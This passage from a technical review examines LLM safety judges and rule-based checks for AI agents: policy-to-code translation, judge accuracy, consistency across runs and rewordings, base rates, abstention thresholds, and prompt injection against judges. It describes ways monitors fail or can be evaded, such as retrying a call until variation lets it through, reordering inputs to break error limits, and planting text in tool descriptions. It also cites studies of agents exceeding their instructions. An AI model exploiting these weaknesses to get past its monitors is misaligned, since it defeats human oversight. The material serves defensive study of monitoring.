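Many safety policies contain checkable conditions in ordinary prose, and a language model can translate them into code once, before the agent runs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The translated rule reads each window's position and calls the closing tool for any above 20. If the inputs for that call cannot be validated, the rule becomes advisory.

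Even a condition that code can settle may be mistranslated into a rule. When Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the policies of simulated customer-service desks, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could start. An automatic check of the rules against the list of tools repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop for structural faults like this one.

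Other faults show up only when the rules are run on real calls. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded sessions and found that one rule refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in sessions that had completed their task correctly. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that uses generated code for arithmetic and dates, such as baggage allowances, and a reviewing model for other questions. At first, the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct calls that wrote data. After the model saw some of these alarms and revised the code once, the rate on new airline tasks was 1.4%. Such tests find errors in the cases they include, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a policy that runs as code may still lack an exception that nobody thought of.

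### Whether models can tell the two apart

All of this assumes someone has already separated the conditions that code can check from the rest. A small team that writes its own rules can do this by hand. A bank's agent has to follow regulators' rules, which contain thousands of separate conditions, so the bank may want to ask a model which ones code can settle. Rhodes tested whether models can do this sorting.

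The study covers 832 predicates, Rhodes's term for the separate conditions that a rule imposes. Two groups served as clear cases: 120 instructions from IFEval, a test whose instructions are checkable by design, and 80 tasks from MT-Bench, which tests the quality of open-ended answers. Another 175 predicates came from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent. The remaining 328 were synthetic, with known answers. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every predicate as decidable or as needing judgment, with no option to hedge. Rhodes repeated the labelling with the models' instructions and the predicates reworded, for a total of about 22,000 labels.

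Rhodes measures agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of predicates on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement between each pair of models (κ) was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA. The models split on 65% of the AI Act predicates and 52% of the FINRA predicates. Much of the disagreement arose because some models were stricter than others. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 predicates as decidable, while Llama classified 145 as decidable, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41.

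A model can err by over-claiming, which means calling a judgment question decidable, or by under-claiming, which means the reverse. The table gives both rates for regulatory text and the over-claiming rate for the credit agent's rules. (Some of the regulatory rates follow from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports.)

| Model | Over-claims, regulatory text | Under-claims, regulatory text | Over-claims, agent rules |
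|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

On regulatory text, two models lean towards over-claiming and two towards under-claiming. GPT-4o looks like the cautious choice on these results, but it over-claims more than the other three models on the agent's rules. All four err in the dangerous direction much more often on those rules than on regulatory text. Rhodes's explanation is that agent rules look mechanical. They mention fields such as customer_consent_logged, which suggests that code could look up the answer, although deciding whether the customer really consented may take judgment.

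To test whether the instructions had been too vague, Rhodes wrote a much more detailed version, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of contested predicates fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. But the models were right about only 57.7% of the 71 predicates on which they newly agreed, and a program that called every predicate decidable would have scored 74.6% on the same set. With eight different, equally correct examples, the models' new agreements were 75.9% accurate, on a partly different set of predicates. For the agent's rules, the contested share stayed at 33%.

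The study's main weakness is its reference labels, which the error rates depend on. A language model assigned the labels for the regulatory text. If that model is biased, the first two columns partly measure disagreement with its labels. The disagreement among the four models does not depend on the reference labels, but judging which model is right does. Rhodes also had one person label 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between the models was again low, with κ from 0.34 to 0.48, but they all leaned the same way, under-claiming on 45% to 85% of the checkable rules and over-claiming on 3% to 18% of the others. Rhodes attributes this to using whole rules instead of single conditions. Whatever the cause, the finding that models err in opposite directions on regulation still lacks support from human labels.

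The evidence of over-claiming on agent rules comes from just 24 predicates, all from one company's agent. The company's rule set marks 20 of them as needing both code and a judge, and Rhodes counts these as judgment. This is reasonable because code alone would leave part of each predicate unchecked, but it produces higher rates than a narrower definition would. If the 20 were counted as decidable, only four judgment predicates would remain, too few to support any rate.

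GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 also date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how the best current models would perform. Rhodes later added a small model trained to reason at length before answering, and it over-claimed on 92% of the judgment predicates in the agent's rules. This is some evidence that more deliberation doesn't solve the problem, though a result from a small model is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

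### How COVER builds the boundary

Rhodes's remedy is a procedure called COVER ("corroborate-then-verify"). It uses the models' labels only to decide which predicates to try first, then tests a piece of code for each.

1. Several models label the predicate. Those that all of them call decidable go to the front of the queue, and others may follow if the budget allows.
2. A model writes a check, consisting of named facts to read from the record of an action and a decision rule that code applies to them.
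3. COVER rejects the check if it merely restates the predicate as a single fact. A check that reads "the agent gave no restructuring advice: true or false" would leave the whole judgment to the model that fills in the fact.
4. The facts must come from fields that the surrounding system writes and the agent cannot. A check on customer_consent_logged fails here, because the agent sets that field itself.
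5. Changing one of the facts must change the result for at least one record. Otherwise the check always gives the same answer.
6. The result must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning. If D is the set of test records, c the check and ρ the rewording, COVER computes the share |{x ∈ D : c(x) = c(ρ(x))}| / |D| and compares it with a threshold.
7. If the check passes every test, it replaces the judge for that predicate. If it fails one, lacks a field or crashes, the predicate goes to the judge.

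Unanimity alone is precise on regulatory text, where 97% of the predicates that all four models called decidable were decidable according to the reference labels. But it finds only 21% of the decidable predicates. On the agent's rules, where the models make the same mistakes, its precision drops to 83%, with 7 of 41 predicates wrong. COVER admitted 20 of the 73 agent predicates and was wrong on 3, so its precision of 85% is barely higher than unanimity's, and it leaves far more work for the judge. On the half of the data that Rhodes had set aside, the two methods were practically equal, at 90.0% and 89.5%. The 36 records were also synthetic. COVER is better understood as a list of sensible tests for a check than as a proven way to find the boundary.

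Rhodes had first tried the simpler approach of accepting a check if it agreed with a language model judge on test cases. Requiring full agreement admitted 43 of 173 AI Act predicates, of which 79.1% were decidable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict on every case, so a check could match it without examining anything. Of the other 27, 66.7% were decidable, barely above the 62.2% for all predicates with varying verdicts. Agreement showed that code could reproduce the judge's answers, including any mistakes the judge shared with the models that had nominated the predicate.

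COVER cannot establish that a check covers everything its predicate requires. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the generated check tested only one of them. The check could be stable, sensitive to its inputs and based on trustworthy fields, and still pass an action that broke the other two. Comparing the check with the meaning of the rule would again require a judge. Rhodes also assumes that nobody writes predicates to deceive the procedure.

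### How a wrong sorting goes unnoticed

A system that sends only unresolved cases to a language model judge has to determine which cases are unresolved. This requires judgment, whether by a person writing the rules or by a model as the agent runs. If a firm's rule clears every disclosure that mentions a conflict, the judge never assesses whether the firm has disclosed all *material* conflicts. Because the rule has given an answer, there is no gap by the definitions used here, and the log shows an ordinary pass.

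The opposite mistake is easier to find, because every unnecessary call to the judge takes time and costs money. A team trying to lower its bill will look for these calls and replace them with code, and it may also replace some calls that do need judgment.

Errors also accumulate within a rule. If each of a rule's n predicates has an independent probability e of being sorted wrongly, the probability that all are sorted correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten predicates and a 5% error rate. The errors in Rhodes's study were not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that sorting can look accurate for individual predicates and still mishandle many rules.

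Rules that clear a case need stricter review than rules that block one. A blocking rule applied to a question that needs judgment will eventually stop something harmless, and the user will object. Nobody complains when a clearing rule has the same fault, so its errors only come to light if someone regularly samples the cases that rules have cleared and rechecks them against the original wording of the policy.

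## How far a language model's verdict can be trusted

When no declaration or fixed rule settles a case, the outcome depends on the language model judge alone. A designer therefore needs to know how often the judge's verdicts match human labels, whether it repeats them on the same input, whether they stay the same when the policy is reworded, and whether it can identify the doubtful ones. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, for example by giving the same wrong verdict every time. This section covers only errors made when no attacker is trying to influence the judge.

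### Accuracy on recorded sessions

Wang and Gao compared five judges on 5,219 agent sessions from four public collections. R-Judge has short sessions that cover many kinds of risk, and ATBench500 has sessions that test for unsafe agent behaviour. TraceSafe contains tool calls that its makers altered, and MCPHunt tests whether private data leaks from one MCP server to another. Four of the judges write out their reasons, while the fifth, JEV, only picks from fixed answers and gives each a probability. Each cell below gives precision, recall and the share of sessions that received a valid verdict, in percent.

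| Collection (sessions) | JEV | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (564) | 93 / 85 / 99 | 99 / 88 / 98 | 57 / 89 / 100 | 100 / 89 / 64 | 99 / 79 / 92 |
| ATBench500 (500) | 89 / 99 / 98 | 97 / 77 / 84 | 54 / 93 / 100 | 100 / 88 / 30 | 98 / 34 / 82 |
| TraceSafe (540) | 72 / 64 / 95 | 92 / 60 / 89 | 60 / 69 / 100 | 100 / 11 / 33 | 94 / 22 / 89 |
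| MCPHunt (3,615) | 55 / 69 / 94 | 80 / 31 / 96 | 36 / 51 / 100 | 73 / 11 / 66 | 76 / 14 / 97 |

The same judge can do well on one collection and poorly on another. GLM-5.2 caught 88% of the unsafe sessions in R-Judge but only 31% of those in MCPHunt, so a team that tested it only on R-Judge would overestimate it. R-Judge sessions are shorter, with a median of 3 steps against 12 in MCPHunt. They also date from 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Both leading judges did worse on long sessions. JEV's F1 fell from 85.2 on sessions of 5 to 8 steps to 57.5 on those with more than 16, and GLM-5.2's fell from 78.5 to 50.6. But most of the long sessions come from MCPHunt, so their subject may matter as much as their length.

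Accuracy would have hidden most of this, because a judge that passed every MCPHunt session would have reached 78.0%, close to JEV's 80.2% and GLM-5.2's 84.1%.

Missing verdicts also fall mostly on unsafe sessions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published rates on ATBench500 imply that it gave a valid verdict on about 135 of the 250 safe sessions but only 16 of the 250 unsafe ones. GLM-5.2 failed to give one on 82 sessions in the same collection, about 69 of them unsafe. Whatever the cause, if a program treated a missing verdict as a pass, most of the sessions it let through this way would be unsafe. Claude Code avoids this by blocking an action when the judge returns nothing.

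Wang and Gao themselves revised the labels for TraceSafe and MCPHunt, which together make up 80% of the sessions. They had good reason to, because the old labels counted an agent as unsafe even when it had resisted a planted instruction. But the scores on these collections partly measure agreement with Wang and Gao's own interpretation, and they recommend independently reviewed labels for future work.

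### Agreement with people

People who label sessions also disagree with each other, which limits how high any judge can score. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, two annotators independently labelled each of 160 sessions as safe or unsafe. They agreed on 128 sessions, or 80.0%. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched 78.1% of the individual labels. The highest possible score was 90%, because any verdict on the 32 disputed sessions would contradict one of the annotators. Even where the annotators agreed, the judge matched them only 85.2% of the time.

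Agreement figures can also greatly overstate how reliable a judge is. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents go beyond what users ask of them. Three people labelled 200 runs on four questions, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of three judges. The table gives the raw agreement and, in brackets, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

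| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the files it needed and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it do what the user asked? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it change its environment needlessly? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

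The question about the environment is the closest to a safety verdict. On that question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people in 98% of runs, but kappa was about zero. Both figures can be true because violations were rare. Suppose the judge and the annotators each flagged two of the 200 runs, but never the same one. They would agree on 196 runs, or 98%, but the agreement expected by chance would be 98.02%, so kappa would be −0.01. A judge could therefore miss every violation and still agree with people 98% of the time. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to the rarity of violations, not to guessing. That explanation is reasonable, but a sample with so few violations cannot show that a judge would catch one.

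They also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where a judge must track many actions. This fits the decline on long sessions in Wang and Gao's data.

Some judges err mainly by flagging safe cases as unsafe. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, an annotator checked 855 pairs of responses that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had judged. The judge had found 95% to 100% of the unsafe cases, depending on the type of response, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern on most of its tests. A designer therefore cannot assume that a judge errs on the side of caution, and has to test it on cases like those it will judge in use.

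### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Some disagreements between judges have little to do with the facts of a case. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether a chatbot's answers were safe. They used 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters.

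On the English questions about violence and crime, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On regulated advice they agreed 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. A large part of the difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the regulated advice unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly called the same answers safe. This is a dispute about policy, and a vote among the six judges would only show which view is more common. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judges were right, and it covers chatbot answers rather than agents' actions. Still, many session verdicts raise similar questions, such as whether an agent should have made a payment without asking again.

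Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found the model better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. It labeled one Hindi translation unsafe because the answer had no warning, but passed the English original, which had no warning either. A similar weakness would matter in case C, where the judge relies on a tool description that may omit what happens to archived records after thirty days.

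### Asking the same question twice

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) sent five judges identical prompts several times, and even at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of runs gave different verdicts.

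One remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that on general tasks, where judges compared answers, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. At the prices Wang and Gao recorded for GLM-5.2, 11 trials would cost about $0.16 per session. Voting also removes only the random part of the error, so if a judge is wrong in most of its runs, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

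Variation between runs matters more when an agent can try again. Suppose a judge blocks a dangerous call in 95% of runs and the runs are independent. An agent that makes the call ten times has a 40% chance of getting it through at least once, even if it doesn't intend to deceive the judge. Storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical calls would prevent this, although an agent that rephrases the call would get a new verdict.

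### Rewording the policy

A judge receives a written policy together with the session, and its verdict should depend on the policy's meaning, not its wording. Weng and colleagues tested this in four steps, using sessions from R-Judge and ASSEBench. People had labelled each ASSEBench session under both a strict and a lenient standard.

1. Run the judge three times on the identical prompt. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is the judge's *jitter*, and the majority verdict serves as the reference.
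2. Rewrite the policy without changing its meaning. One rewrite changes the sentence structure, another replaces words ("must not" becomes "is prohibited from"), and another moves exceptions out of the clauses they qualify and into a section at the front. Three annotators must all agree that the new text keeps the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and risk threshold. Verdicts should stay the same.
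3. Replace a strict policy with a lenient one that covers the same risks, so that "any violation" becomes "clear and significant violations". Some verdicts should now change, and only from unsafe to safe.
4. Separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. A session is ambiguous if its strict and lenient human labels differ. A verdict that flips on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite counts as an *unreasonable* flip.

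For an equivalent rewrite T, the researchers subtract the jitter from the share of verdicts that flip:

Δ_flip(T) = P_flip(T) − P_jitter.

GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites, but it also changed 6.8% when the prompt was unchanged, so the wording explains only about 1 percentage point. The table gives the results for four small, inexpensive judges and one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

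| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient | Unreasonable share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

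Moving the exceptions was the most harmful change for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Real safety policies contain many exceptions, and a team tidying its policy document might well gather them in one place. Gemini 3 Flash's excess of 7.6% leaves out 153 rewrites for which it returned malformed output. If each of these counted as a flip, the excess would be 26.6%.

Language model judges evidently read the policy, but they also react to features of the text that should not matter. In tests by Weng and colleagues, switching to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those changes went in the expected direction. The most harmful equivalent rewrite, which altered only the sentence structure, changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond jitter. These results do not quite support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes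 "with comparable strength".

The human labels give a rough target for how many verdicts a lenient policy should change, since the test itself sets none. The strict and lenient labels differ on half of the sessions in the ASSEBench sample. If the sessions in this step kept that balance, people would have changed about 50% of the labels. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few.

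GPT-5.6 Sol, the frontier judge, had no excess flips, which suggests that more capable models can still follow a policy's meaning after it is rewritten, though one such model cannot show how the effect changes with capability. Of all its flips, including those due to jitter, 31% were unreasonable. A judge whose flips fell at random would score about 30%, because half of the sample is clear and three of the five rewrites behind the count are equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining instability therefore looks like noise that affects clear and ambiguous cases alike. This is better than being misled by wording, but a reviewer cannot find the unstable verdicts by looking for difficult cases.

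The researchers combine the results into a single score between 0 and 1. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol gets 0.54, and the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini gets 0.70. GPT-5.6 Sol loses points only for its unreasonable share, and the score's weights reflect the researchers' own priorities, so the separate figures are more informative than the ranking.

The ranking of judges also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small judges under the main policy and the largest under a second one. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A team that edits its policy should therefore rerun the judge on stored cases before using the new text, even if the edit looks cosmetic. All of these tests used short English policies, and a bank's rulebook with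 hundreds of clauses might cause more problems.

A judge can give the same wrong verdict in every run, so stability and accuracy need separate tests. In one case from the study, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge wrongly labeled the session unsafe in every run under the original policy. It changed its verdict to safe only when the exceptions were moved to the front of the policy.

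### What a flag is worth when danger is rare

Even a judge with respectable error rates produces mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare enough. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 80 of its 5,075 flags are correct, or about 1.6%. In general,

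precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of actions that are dangerous.

Better recall would hardly help, because a judge that caught every dangerous action would still have a precision of only 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

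Studies of agent monitoring often assume that danger is much more common than 1 in 1,000 cases. *StepShield* (2026) reports a judge with a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, and calculates that 60% of its alerts would be correct if 8.1% of cases were dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, 1.7% of its alerts would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an agent's misbehaviour before it happens, uses a rate of 8%. It bases this on the share of user requests that are malicious, the closest available substitute it identifies for the rate of misbehaviour. Even at 8%, no model it tested kept both misses and false alarms low enough for real use.

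Fixed rules can raise a judge's precision without changing the judge. If rules correctly clear 95,000 of the harmless actions in the example, the judge receives only 5,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. It then flags 80 dangerous actions and 245 harmless ones, so about 25% of its flags are correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the actions that rules leave undecided tend to be harder to classify. Still, the gain in precision is a reason besides cost to apply rules before the judge.

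A verdict of "harmless" has limits too, as in case C, where the judge contradicts a supplier's declaration of danger. In the invented example of 1,000 tools, suppliers declared 56 tools dangerous, and 40 of these were destructive. If the judge has the error rates above and its errors are unrelated to what the supplier declared, it would call 8 of the 40 destructive tools harmless, along with about 15 of the 16 harmless ones. A tool that the supplier calls dangerous and the judge calls harmless would therefore be destructive about a third of the time. That risk is far too high to skip a prompt before a call that could delete customer data.

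### Judges that abstain

A judge would be more useful if it abstained on the cases it was likely to get wrong. To do this, a system needs a confidence score that is higher for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. It could ask the model how sure it is, but *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that judges systematically express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

Another possible sign of whether a verdict is right is the probability that the model assigns to the word it chose as its verdict. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) point out in *VERDI* that many commercial models do not make these probabilities available, and that they often exceed 0.999 when the model has to answer in a structured format. A score that is nearly always 0.999 cannot separate good verdicts from bad ones. On three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong. Given one correct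 and one incorrect verdict picked at random, they ranked the correct one higher in only 32% to 49% of cases, while chance would give 50%. Qi and colleagues instead computed a score from the judge's written reasoning, for example from how well its intermediate checks fit its final verdict, and reached 56% to 70% on the same models.

A model's written reasons are not always reliable, however. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of harmful agent behaviour, but replaced it with another model because Sonnet's reasoning often contradicted the score it returned.

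A system with a usable score still needs a threshold below which it abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to choose a threshold that limits the error rate among accepted verdicts.

1. Set aside a number of cases with known correct verdicts.
2. Run the judge on each case and record its verdict and an uncertainty score U, which is highest when the model gives both possible verdicts a probability of 50%.
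3. For a possible threshold t, count the m cases with U ≤ t and the w cases among them that the judge got wrong.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, since w/m may be low by luck. The limit is the highest error rate at which w or fewer errors among m cases would still have a 5% chance of occurring.
5. Choose the largest t for which this limit stays below the target α, there and at every smaller threshold.
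6. In use, accept verdicts with U ≤ t and abstain on the rest.

If R(t) is the true error rate among accepted verdicts, the procedure aims for

Pr(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the 5% from the fourth step. For example, if a threshold accepts 200 of the set-aside cases and the judge got 4 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit is 4.5%. That threshold meets a target of 5% and fails a target of 4%. With no errors at all, it takes 59 accepted cases to meet a target of 5% and 299 to meet a target of 1%.

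Badshah and colleagues give a judge that is too uncertain a second attempt before it abstains. The system searches the web, shows the judge the results and applies a second threshold to the new verdict. They tested the method on factual questions, with four fairly small models as judges. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration. With a strict target of 5%, however, the system never accepted verdicts on more than 21% of cases, and on one set of difficult questions it accepted at most 2%. With a target of 20%, searching for evidence raised one judge's acceptance rate on another set from 7% to 82%. A safety judge might benefit in the same way from reading a tool's source code before abstaining, but the study did not cover agent safety.

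According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), if each verdict is simply right or wrong, a judge with an overall error rate μ above the target α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its cases, however good its confidence score. It reaches this minimum only if it abstains solely on cases it would have got wrong. For a judge that errs in 15% of cases and a target of 5%, the minimum is 10.5%, and with a realistic confidence score the abstention rate will be considerably higher.

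For safety classification, the target also has to apply to the right error rate, which is the share of *dangerous* cases that the judge confidently passes. If the target covers all cases and 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 0.1% and meets a 5% target without ever abstaining. The designer therefore needs enough dangerous cases to calibrate on. Anthropic's 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions would be too few for a 5% target even if the judge had caught them all.

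### When the error limit fails

The calculation assumes that the set-aside cases and the cases that arise in use are independent draws from the same source. Badshah and colleagues write that any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation requires recalibration. But they found that their thresholds still held after three months, even though the web searches by then returned largely different pages. The new pages were apparently about as helpful as the old ones, so the judge's error rate barely moved.

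Larger changes are more harmful. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested a related method by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate exceeded its target. A monitor that learned the correct answer after every case prevented all these failures, but agent operators rarely get such feedback, because nobody checks most of the actions a judge passes. An agent's cases also change often, because users connect new servers, suppliers update their tools, and a new model may replace the agent or the judge.

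*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes calibrating a separate threshold for each known type of case and using a cautious one for inputs that fit none of them. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift and recalibrating when it grows too large. Recalibrating takes little computing, but someone has to label new cases each time.

An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. A 5% limit allows one accepted verdict in twenty to be wrong, averaged over ordinary cases. An attacker who finds one of those mistakes can repeat it, and then every accepted verdict on the attacker's calls is wrong. The attacker does not need to create new cases. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) only rearranged existing medical and mathematical questions into the least favourable order. A fixed confidence threshold then exceeded its error limit in 14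 of 16 tests, and standard calibration did so in 4. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but it accepted no answers in 9 of the 16 tests.

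## Injected content and labels of where text came from

An attacker may have written some of the text that the judge reads, and could use it to cause a wrong verdict rather than wait for the judge to make a mistake. The argument for this risk has three premises.

1. To classify a tool, an action or a session, a judge has to read something about it.
2. The party under judgment, or an outsider, may have written part of that text.
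3. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a judge may follow text that it should only examine.

If all three are true, whoever wrote that text may control part of the verdict.

A language model judge has to read some text, though designers can choose how much, and who wrote that text depends on what the judge classifies. If it classifies a tool, it reads a name, description and list of inputs that all come from the tool's supplier. If it classifies an action, it reads inputs that the agent wrote, often after reading documents from elsewhere. If it classifies a session, it reads a record that contains every email and web page the agent opened. An agent that used only its owner's tools and files would largely avoid injected content, but many agents are useful because they read other people's text.

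There is good evidence that models confuse instructions with data. Developers put separators between the parts of a prompt, but according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model still processes everything as one sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when the tags marking the speaker conflicted with the style of the writing, the style had more influence on how models internally represented who was speaking. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which planted text manipulated judge models. Detectors that look for such text miss much of it when used alone.

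*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that protect agents, using AgentDojo, a common test in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its user's task. Without a defence, 22% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was between 5% and 15% with five existing detectors, and 1% or less with the paper's own detector. A low rate on known attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones.

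### Whether newer models solve the problem

Some newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external test of this kind. The older Opus 4.5 did far worse on a different Gray Swan test, where attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

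However, progress is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, against the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A designer therefore cannot infer a judge's resistance from its age or size, and many judges are cheaper than the models that set these records.

Low attack success rates also leave some risk. If an attack failed in all 129 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each had an independent 0.5% chance of following it, about 50 would do so.

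A more basic problem is that these tests measure whether an agent carries out a planted instruction, while a judge can reach a wrong verdict just by believing a false statement. In case C, an incomplete description of archive_records would mislead even a judge that perfectly separated instructions from data. Better models make the problem smaller, but as long as judges rely on what they read, designers also need to control what reaches the judge.

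### Withholding text from the judge

The simplest defence is to withhold untrusted text from the judge, so that an outsider cannot use that text to influence it directly. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, strips part of the record before its judge reads it. But the withheld text may contain evidence the judge needs. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, a judge that sees the payment but not the bill cannot tell whether the account number matches the one on the bill.

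In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) give a rough idea of how much worse a judge performs when it has less information. They built about 6,200 artificial sessions with two kinds of misuse. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless one by one. In others, a tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent either follows or ignores. The table gives the recall of one model, Gemma 4, at a false positive rate of at most 10%.

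| What the judge reads | What it judges | Recall, split-up requests | Recall, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | the agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole session so far | the agent's action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| The whole session so far | the overall intent of the tasks | 95.6% | no usable threshold |

Recall fell by 16 to 18 percentage points when the judge saw only the current message. This probably overstates the effect of withholding only outsiders' text, because the judge in the first row also couldn't see the user's requests.

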